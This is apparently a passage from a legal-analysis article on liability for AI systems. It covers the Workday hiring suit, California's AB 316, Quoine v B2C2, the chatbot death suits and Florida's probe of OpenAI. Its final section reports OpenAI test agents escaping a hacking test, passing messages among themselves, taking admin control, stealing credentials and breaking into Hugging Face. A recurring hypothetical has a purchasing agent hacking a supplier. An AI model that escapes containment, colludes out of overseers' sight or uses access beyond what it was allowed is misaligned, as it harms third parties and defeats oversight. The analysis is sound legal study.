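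The plaintiffs later added claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that it could be liable under that law only if its customers were, and Lin disagreed in June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin reasoned that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. The plaintiffs can therefore pursue Workday under California law without first establishing that each employer is liable.

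No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Lin has mostly ruled on motions to dismiss, where a judge decides whether the plaintiffs would have a claim if everything they alleged were true. In May 2025 Lin provisionally certified a nationwide group for the age claim so that other applicants could join, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argues that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

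On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. This is a good argument against trying everyone's claim together, but it could weaken Workday's position on agency, because the customers' power to configure the software is part of the control that would make Workday their agent. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets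 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

### The defence that California abolished

In California, where Workday has its headquarters, civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can no longer argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike the Idaho and Utah statutes, AB 316 does not mention legal personhood. Mills reports a similar rule in Connecticut, where employers have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

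California's ban was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) cites Air Canada as having tried the defence, but the committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The bill's sponsors wanted to settle the question before companies could spend decades litigating it. Schneier makes an economic argument for such rules. If companies had to answer for the mistakes of human writers, lawyers and doctors but not for those of AI systems, they would have a financial incentive to replace the humans.

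TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that the bill could impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) rejects this reading, because the bill removes one theoretical defence and leaves the basis for liability unchanged. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also worried that courts would exclude evidence about an AI system that was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The legislature then added a subsection under which defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including with evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can still show that another "person or entity" was at fault.

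Suppose the hinge supplier sued the furniture maker in California over its purchasing agent's break-in. The furniture maker could not avoid liability by saying that the agent attacked the server on its own. It could try to show that the records were already lost before the agent got in, or that no reasonable business would have expected purchasing software to attack a supplier. It could also blame the developer for selling an unsafe agent, or the supplier for neglecting its own security. But it probably could not ask a jury to assign some of the fault to the agent, which is not a person and presumably not an "entity" either.

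The supplier must still prove every element of negligence, so this is not strict liability. A furniture maker that took reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising the agent would win.

The Assembly committee also wondered whether the owners of a rogue AI would compare it to an employee acting outside the scope of the job, for whose acts an employer is not vicariously liable. AB 316 probably rules out this defense when it amounts to saying that the AI acted autonomously.

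Courts will find it harder to separate foreseeability from autonomy. An earlier legislative analysis, which the committee quotes, predicted that defendants would argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Yet the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A developer who cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously can apparently use the same logs and experts to show that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Its scope will depend on how specifically courts define the harm that a defendant should have foreseen. If they ask only whether an agent with internet access might damage somebody's computer, almost nothing will be unforeseeable, as the Law Commission recognised. If the supplier has to show that a purchasing agent could foreseeably break into a server and delete invoices,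 it could still lose, and nobody would pay for the missing records.

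## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The Munich court could order Google to stop repeating a false claim without asking what anyone at Google knew. Many other legal rules do depend on what somebody knew, which makes them hard to apply when software acts without anyone watching. The judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) knew of no earlier case that raised this problem about mistakes in contracts made by trading algorithms, and they disagreed about the answer.

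### Ether at 250 times the price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter priced these offers using data from other exchanges.

B2C2, an English company, traded on Quoine's exchange through a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run without a starting price, so Boonen set it to offer Ether for sale at 10 Bitcoin each when there were too few orders. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

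On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter, which lost its access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Quoine received no warning because the relevant alert was switched off. Over the next six days, the remaining orders ran out.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed Ether from Quoine. On the night of April 19, the exchange's software estimated what it would cost them to buy that Ether back. So few sellers were left that the estimate was enormous. The software therefore flagged both customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer, which by then was B2C2's.

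In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,093 Bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12. Pulsar had only 13.5 Bitcoin in its account, but the software spent about 3,000 on its behalf without checking the balance. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the Bitcoin back.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract because under Quoine's terms a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the trades had never been binding, because the customers had made them by mistake.

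### When a mistake undoes a contract

Courts usually judge an agreement by what the parties outwardly said and did. Gervais and Nay give the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which the court held a man to the sale of his farm although he said he had been joking. Nobody could rely on a contract if people could escape one by proving what they had privately thought.

Unilateral mistake, where only one side is mistaken, is an exception. It depends on what the other side knew, because someone who knows about a mistake has not been misled by appearances. The Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judgment in the case, describes an earlier dispute over printers sold online at the wrong price. The first buyer realised the price was too good to be true and alerted his friends, who also ordered printers. The buyers could not enforce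 the sales.

Singapore has two versions of the doctrine. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. The second version comes from equity, a body of rules that English judges developed to soften the common law. It applies even if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake, but that party must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, so a court can set it aside while protecting innocent third parties.

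At common law, a party cannot escape a contract just because it was mistaken about the background to the deal. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. A seller in that position can enforce the sale even if he knows that the buyer has misjudged the oats, but not if he knows that the buyer thinks the contract promises old oats.

### The programmer's state of mind

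Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. If only a person's knowledge at the time of a trade counted, a company could escape the law of mistake by letting software do its trading.

Quoine asked the trial judge to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the deal. The judge thought this artificial, because they had chosen to trade without meeting. He compared B2C2's program to a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention is that of the cook who adds the ingredients and turns it on. But a trading program acts long after anyone has instructed it, so he reasoned that the relevant knowledge is that of the programmer who made it work as it did.

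Four of the five appeal judges agreed. They reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour could be traced back to Boonen's choices. They also extended the period in which knowledge counts up to the moment of the contract, so the rule also covers a programmer or operator who learns of a mistake after the program is written and leaves it running to exploit that mistake.

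The programmer also does not have to foresee the exact mistake. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They found that he was not trying to do so. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in freak conditions, and had cut it from a very high number to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail what might cause one. His email came too late to show what he knew before the trades, and the majority doubted that a man who had planned to exploit a mistake would have reacted that way.

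The majority also held that nobody had been mistaken about the terms. Both programs had done what they were designed to do, and the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. This finding was enough to defeat the common-law defence, so the majority discussed Boonen's knowledge on the assumption that there had been a relevant mistake. A later court that dislikes the programmer's-knowledge rule could give it less weight for that reason.

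One objection to the majority's approach is that it seems to reward programmers for not thinking. The less Boonen had considered why anyone would pay 10 Bitcoin for an Ether, the stronger B2C2's case became. The majority's best reply is that everyone had agreed to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results. Quoine could have put a proper cancellation clause in its contract.

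### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented because he thought the majority's test almost impossible to satisfy. It required Boonen either to foresee these particular trades or to believe that any trade at his price, in any market conditions, must be a mistake. A human trader who sees a price quoted per pound instead of per piece recognises the error by looking at the market that day. The majority's test excluded that context because the computers were not aware of it.

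Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have taken the price for anything but a gross error. Clearly none could. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see that nothing had happened in the wider market to explain the price, and he blamed a breakdown in his email.

He agreed that the common-law version did not fit, but would have set the trades aside in equity, where a court can refuse if doing so would harm somebody else. That condition could have prevented him from setting them aside, because B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. However, B2C2 did not rely on this as a reason to let the trades stand.

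To show that his test was not unusual, Mance pointed out that courts already judge dishonesty by an objective standard, even in criminal cases. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in those cases the court first establishes what the defendant actually knew and then asks whether an honest person with that knowledge would have behaved the same way. Mance's test assumes that knowledge too, by supposing that somebody had been watching. B2C2 recognised the error as soon as it looked, and Mance left open whether a trader who merely should have recognised it would also lose the deal.

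On these facts the dissent seems fairer, since B2C2 would only have lost a windfall. But its approach would make trades less certain. Market makers balance a trade on one exchange against trades on others, so they need to know quickly whether each will stand. A price 250 times too high is obviously an error, but traders could argue for years about whether a price 40% too high was one.

### An agent that nobody programmed line by line

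Both rules come from a dispute about programs that followed fixed instructions. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could "be said to have a mind of its own". No decision since 2024 appears to have applied the programmer's-knowledge rule to such a system or departed from it.

Suppose the hinge supplier lists a $4 hinge at 4 cents by mistake, and the furniture maker's purchasing agent orders 100,000 of them. A human clerk would have known the price was wrong, so the supplier could have gotten out of the sale.

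Under the majority's rule, a court would look for a person who knew the price was a mistake. The developer trained the model before the listing existed and wrote no instructions about hinge prices. The manager told the agent to cut costs and never saw the order. So there may be no one who knew. The supplier could argue that a business that lets an agent spend its money should expect it to come across mistyped prices. But in equity the supplier would also have to show unconscionable conduct, and asking for lower costs is not underhand.

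The rule would still apply to a manager who told the agent to look for pricing errors, or who noticed the order and let it go through. That gives managers some reason not to read their agents' logs, although a court could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Suppose the agent's log contains a note, written just before it placed the order, that the price is probably a typo. If a clerk had written the note, a court could ordinarily treat the company as knowing what the clerk knew. To reach the same result here, the court would have to treat text generated by software as evidence of knowledge and attribute that knowledge to the furniture maker. Gervais and Nay's approach would allow this without making the agent a legal person, but the majority's rule would not, because it counts only what a human knew. The trial judge quoted a British judge, Lord Briggs, who predicted in a 2018 patent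 case that courts used to identifying a company's governing mind "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots", though there is not yet a method for doing so.

Mance's test is much easier to apply. Any honest buyer who saw a hinge for 4 cents would suspect an error, so the court would not need to know how the model worked. But the court would then be asking only what a reasonable person would have realised, not what anyone actually knew. That is tolerable when the furniture maker merely has to give up a bargain. It would be much harder to accept in a prosecution for an offence that requires actual knowledge, because a manager could go to prison for failing to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed.

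### Who is bound by an automated deal

A court considers the question of mistake only if the programs made a contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal had little difficulty finding that they had. It referred to an English case about a ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by having the machine ready to take money. The customer accepts by paying, even if the owner does not know about it.

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Act, programs can form a contract even if no human reviews it. Gervais and Nay explain that the intention to contract comes from the decision to use the system. The Act treats the program as a tool, so the contract binds the person using it, not the program. The Act's drafters foresaw that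 software might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt.

The Act also has a narrow rule on mistakes that does not depend on what the other side knew. People who make an error while dealing with another party's program can cancel if the program gave them no chance to correct it. They must give prompt notice, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A self-employed hinge maker who typed the wrong price into a purchasing agent's order form might be able to cancel under this rule. Quoine's customers could not have used it even if it had applied in Singapore, because software had placed their orders.

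The United Nations trade-law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which covers systems with unpredictable output. It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025), the commission's published text and guide, attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user cannot avoid this attribution merely because the result was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality".

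The commission also considered a rule for finding a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its deployment. It left this to judges, partly because contract law requires different states of mind for different purposes. A country that adopted the whole model law would therefore still have to choose between the majority's approach and Mance's.

An optional article comes close to Mance's position. It prevents a party from relying on the other side's automated action if the party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. If the supplier's own pricing software had produced the 4-cent price, the supplier would have a good argument under this article and would not need to prove unconscionable conduct. But the article does not settle what a party who was asleep during the trade should have known. UNCITRAL refers to a reasonable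 person in the same situation, which could mean a trader looking at the price or one who, like Boonen, did not know a trade was taking place.

The parties can also agree to exclude this article, and a court might treat a clause like Quoine's, which made filled orders irreversible, as such an exclusion. Businesses that use agents would be wise to decide in advance which trades they can cancel. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated deals. The European Law Institute had not approved the terms as of May.

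## Chatbots linked to deaths: the civil suits and Florida's criminal investigation

The judges in *Quoine* disagreed about whose knowledge counts when software acts and nobody is watching. The same problem arises with chatbots, because a company's employees never see most of the conversations users have with them. Some of those conversations have preceded a death, and several families have sued. Prosecutors in Florida are also investigating whether OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is criminally responsible for its part in a mass shooting. A family can win a civil suit over a badly designed product even if nobody at the company knew about the conversation, but convicting the company without that knowledge is much harder.

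### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, which had close business ties to the company. Her claims included negligence and product liability. The defendants asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service rather than a product and that the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution's First Amendment protected the chatbots' output.

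In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for those about ideas or expressions in the messages. American courts have long kept ideas out of product liability. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide, brought by two readers who had become severely ill after relying on it.

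The distinction between design and ideas is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a book, because a chatbot's design largely determines its words. If a company trains a chatbot to agree with users, and it agrees with a user who expresses despair, the family and the company could dispute whether the response was a design defect or an idea. Conway did not need to resolve this, because some of Garcia's complaints were plainly about design.

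On free speech, Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants had compared it to films and video games without explaining why words assembled by a language model should count as speech. She was only refusing to dismiss the case early, so the company could raise the argument again. The argument is serious, because if no chatbot output were protected, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and human readers would lose out.

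In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges can disagree with that ruling, although bills in Congress would define AI systems as products by statute.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. They claim, under both strict product liability and negligence, that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. They are also suing for wrongful death and under California's unfair competition law. The parents say ChatGPT spent months discussing Adam's suicidal thoughts with him and helped him plan his death. They later alleged that OpenAI had deliberately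 weakened its rules on such conversations, replacing an instruction to refuse with one to keep the user talking. If they can prove that, the earlier rule would be good evidence that a safer design was available.

OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It said that Adam had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required parental permission for minors and barred users from bypassing its safeguards. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI repeats the family's allegation that ChatGPT never refused to take part in these discussions. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation.

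OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence looks weak because OpenAI's own software generated the text. The Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements for much the same reason. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

### When the user's own act comes last

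To show a design defect, a family will usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design. A chatbot could end a conversation about suicide, alert a parent or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. The companies can reply that each of these has drawbacks. Someone in distress may be worse off if the chatbot goes silent, and people may stop confiding in a system that reports them. Those concerns are good reasons to choose one safeguard over another, but they don't make a good case for having none when a child keeps returning to the subject.

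A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must prove that a better warning would have changed someone's behavior. When the user is a teenager, that person is usually a parent, who must convince a jury that they would have restricted the app had they known the risk. Character.AI told users that its characters were not real, but that doesn't warn anyone of the danger of becoming dependent on them.

Causation is the most difficult element to prove. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person, as a jail does, or had caused the mental state that led to the suicide. Many courts now also hold that an act doesn't break the chain if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* relied on similar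 reasoning, because driver inattention was the reason Autopilot needed safeguards.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which then meant more than a million people a week. The estimate helps families who sue, because OpenAI could hardly call such conversations unforeseeable after publishing it. It also helps OpenAI dispute causation. In a group that large and troubled, some people would die even if they had never used a chatbot, so a family needs evidence from the conversations themselves that the chatbot made a difference.

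A jury may also assign part of the fault to the person who died. In California, this only reduces the damages. In Florida, a finding that the person was more than half at fault defeats the claim, although jurors should judge a 14-year-old by what they would expect of a child that age. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy does not help the Raines here, because defendants can still blame another person.

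The rules may be more favorable to victims of a user's crime. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the gunman. She must show that such a crime was foreseeable, but if she does, OpenAI may be unable to shift most of the damages to the gunman the way Tesla shifted two-thirds to McGee. Florida's supreme court held in 1997 that a store accused of poor security could not reduce its share of the damages by blaming the man who had shot a customer in its parking lot. The legislature changed that rule for property owners in 2023, but apparently not for companies that make products.

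### Florida's criminal investigation

The Florida State shooting killed two people and injured six. According to Florida television station WPTV, Attorney General James Uthmeier opened an inquiry into OpenAI in April 2026 after the release of ChatGPT records connected with the case. He widened it to a criminal investigation on April 21.

Florida alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the shooting, asked ChatGPT about guns and ammunition, about when the student union was busiest, and about how many victims it would take to attract national attention. ChatGPT allegedly answered all of these questions, including one he asked a few minutes before the attack about how to operate the gun. OpenAI can argue that these were factual answers to questions that many people ask for innocent reasons. That is true of each question separately, but Florida's case depends on the combination, which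 would probably have worried a person who heard all of the questions from the same student.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), cites the state's rule that someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. The possible defendant is OpenAI rather than ChatGPT; Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that Uthmeier was considering whether the corporation could be criminally liable.

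Prosecutors subpoenaed about two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organization charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the shooting. These records would show who was responsible for the safeguards. In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the matter as an investigation into possible charges.

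### Aiding and abetting without intent

Uthmeier's comparison of ChatGPT to a person leaves out intent. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a helper is guilty only if they consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something to assist it. A librarian who tells a student when the student union is busiest, without intending an attack, commits no crime even if the answer helps the student carry one out. Charging ChatGPT as a person would therefore require evidence of its intent as well as its answers.

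Federal law has a similar requirement. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on AI and criminal liability, cites the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Rosemond*, which requires an act that furthers the offence and an intent to facilitate it. The court applied a similarly strict standard in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for letting the group use their platforms. The relatives lost because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

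Two federal prosecutions show what evidence of intent can look like. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Five of its officers were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after officials repeatedly warned it that some were illegal, but the government dropped its case four days into the trial, after the judge questioned whether prosecutors could prove that FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally.

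Just Security draws three factors from the contrast: how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. OpenAI resembles FedEx on the last two, because it offers a general product that most people use lawfully. Specificity is harder to judge, because ChatGPT's help was more closely tailored to Ikner than a delivery service's could be. That tailoring would be suspicious if an employee had written the answers, but a chatbot tailors its answers to every user, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

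### How a company acquires a guilty mind

Legal systems differ over whose acts and intentions a criminal court can attribute to a company. In *New York Central* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for paying illegal rebates to favoured shippers. Just Security traces the federal rule to this case. Under that rule, a company is guilty of crimes that its employees, even junior ones, commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. States can set their own rules, and some follow the Model Penal Code, which for most serious offences requires the board or a senior manager to have authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it.

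If an OpenAI employee had read Ikner's questions and answered them to help him kill people, *New York Central* would allow a federal court to convict the company. No one has alleged that an employee read them before the shooting. Just Security suggests that courts may eventually ask whether an AI agent acted within the scope of its own "employment" and for the company's benefit. Florida could argue that ChatGPT acted for OpenAI's benefit, since it alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations for training data and subscriptions. But the 1909 rule attributes an employee's crime to the company, so software could take the employee's place only if a court first accepted that it could have a guilty mind. Proposals to convict AI systems themselves face the same difficulty.

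The traditional English rule is narrower, attributing a crime to a company only if someone who represents its "directing mind and will" had the necessary state of mind. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packs on the shelves, because the store manager had failed to check. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco because a store manager was too junior to count as the company. Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes in 2023, so that a senior manager's offence can make the company guilty. In 2025 the government proposed extending this to all crimes, but under both versions a senior manager must still have committed the offence.

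Altman might qualify as a directing mind, and Florida alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. That could connect him with a decision about safeguards, but it would not show that he knew about Ikner, let alone wanted to help him.

Prosecutors could also try to combine what several employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who had split them among several cheques. The court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew, even if none of them knew enough alone. Under this doctrine, called collective knowledge, a company can't escape liability by dividing up its work. Critics object that a company can then be found to have a guilty mind that no person in it had. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the doctrine in a 2010 civil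 fraud case, and courts are generally even less willing to combine employees' innocent states of mind to find intent.

The idea works best when employees hold the pieces of knowledge between them. If one OpenAI engineer knew that safeguards sometimes failed and another knew that some users asked about shootings, together they would know about a general risk, but not about Ikner's plans. OpenAI's servers stored the conversation, but that doesn't mean any employee knew what it said. Prosecutors could call this deliberate ignorance only if someone had strongly suspected the truth and avoided confirming it.

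This could change if people review conversations that the software has flagged. If a reviewer read a user's detailed plans for an attack, a court could probably attribute the reviewer's knowledge to the company. Companies therefore have the same reason not to look as the furniture maker's managers did. Even with that knowledge, a reviewer who failed to call the police would probably lack the intent that aiding and abetting requires.

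### Recklessness as an easier charge

Prosecutors could avoid most of these problems by charging OpenAI over its own carelessness. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which is much worse than ordinary negligence but does not require intent to kill. The case would then depend on what OpenAI's staff knew about the danger of the chatbot's design, and prosecutors would not have to show that anyone knew about Ikner.

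Indiana took a similar approach with Ford, charging the company with reckless homicide after a fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. The state argued that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and had put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. Just Security contrasts this with the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour. Knoller had been warned repeatedly and had seen about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other animals, but she still took them through the apartment building without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder.

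Judging by this evidence, prosecutors would need to show that OpenAI was warned about a specific danger and chose not to take an obvious precaution. The subpoenaed policies might show this, though nothing made public so far comes close to the evidence against Knoller. Prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the precaution would have prevented the shooting. Ikner was apparently already planning an attack and could have found much of the information elsewhere.

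British law has an offence designed for failures of this kind. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if a gross failure in how it manages its activities causes a death and senior management played a substantial part in the failure. Prosecutors would still have to prove causation, but they could combine the failings of many people and would not have to show that any individual was guilty or intended the death.

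### Florida's new proposal and its civil suit

Uthmeier announced on September 8 that he would seek new legislation. Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, describes penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes", while WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) refers to AI products that aid or abet them. Neither specifies what the company must have known or intended, which is the central question. A law requiring intent would add little to the existing rule on accomplices, while one requiring neither knowledge nor intent could make even a careful company guilty because of one bad answer among billions. A law that punished companies for recklessly ignoring known dangers would avoid both problems. The Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would prevent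 any new law from applying to the 2025 shooting.

The state has an easier case to make in the civil suit it filed on June 1 against OpenAI and Altman. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and violations of Florida's consumer protection law, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under the consumer protection law, the state can win by showing that OpenAI's claims about safety were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. A court can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida could therefore collect large penalties on evidence far too weak to convict OpenAI as an accomplice.

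OpenAI moved the suit to federal court because the suit refers to a federal law on children's privacy. In September a judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). The motion also relies on incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other organisations, including the company Hugging Face.

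OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). It has a point about the development ban, which would have a judge in one Florida county supervise research in California while competitors continued theirs. The request to keep minors off ChatGPT is much easier to defend, because it concerns a product OpenAI supplies in Florida and a risk the state describes in its complaint.

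## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Florida's request for an injunction relies partly on an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. This is the closest real event so far to the story of the purchasing agent that broke into the hinge supplier's server. One important difference is that OpenAI had several warnings beforehand.

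### From a hacking test to a real intrusion

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the trouble.

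Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to the company's August statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stuck agents began looking for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. Between July 10 and 13, they got into its systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. About 700 agents took part, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026). Most of them already had the right answer but kept going because they had read that the test also checks how an agent finds the answer, although OpenAI's version did not.

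Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20.

### Six weeks of warnings

The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving each other messages on an internal server meant to supply them with software. OpenAI's two accounts describe what its staff noticed and how they responded.

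| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
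| July 5 | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used |
| July 7 | | Restarted the hacking tests |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning to July 29, when OpenAI shut down the last running copy of the research model. That figure fairly measures how slowly the company reacted, but nothing OpenAI did after July 13 could have prevented the intrusion. The decision to restart on July 7 matters most for a claim by Hugging Face. The agents were back on the internet the next day by a different route and were taking credentials from Hugging Face's servers by July 11.

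According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. But one team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call staff had found it in June. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

On May 26, agents doing unrelated work had already used six leaked Hugging Face credentials to set up a page on its site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. But if anyone at OpenAI noticed the May incident at the time, the company would find it hard to argue that Hugging Face was an unlikely target.

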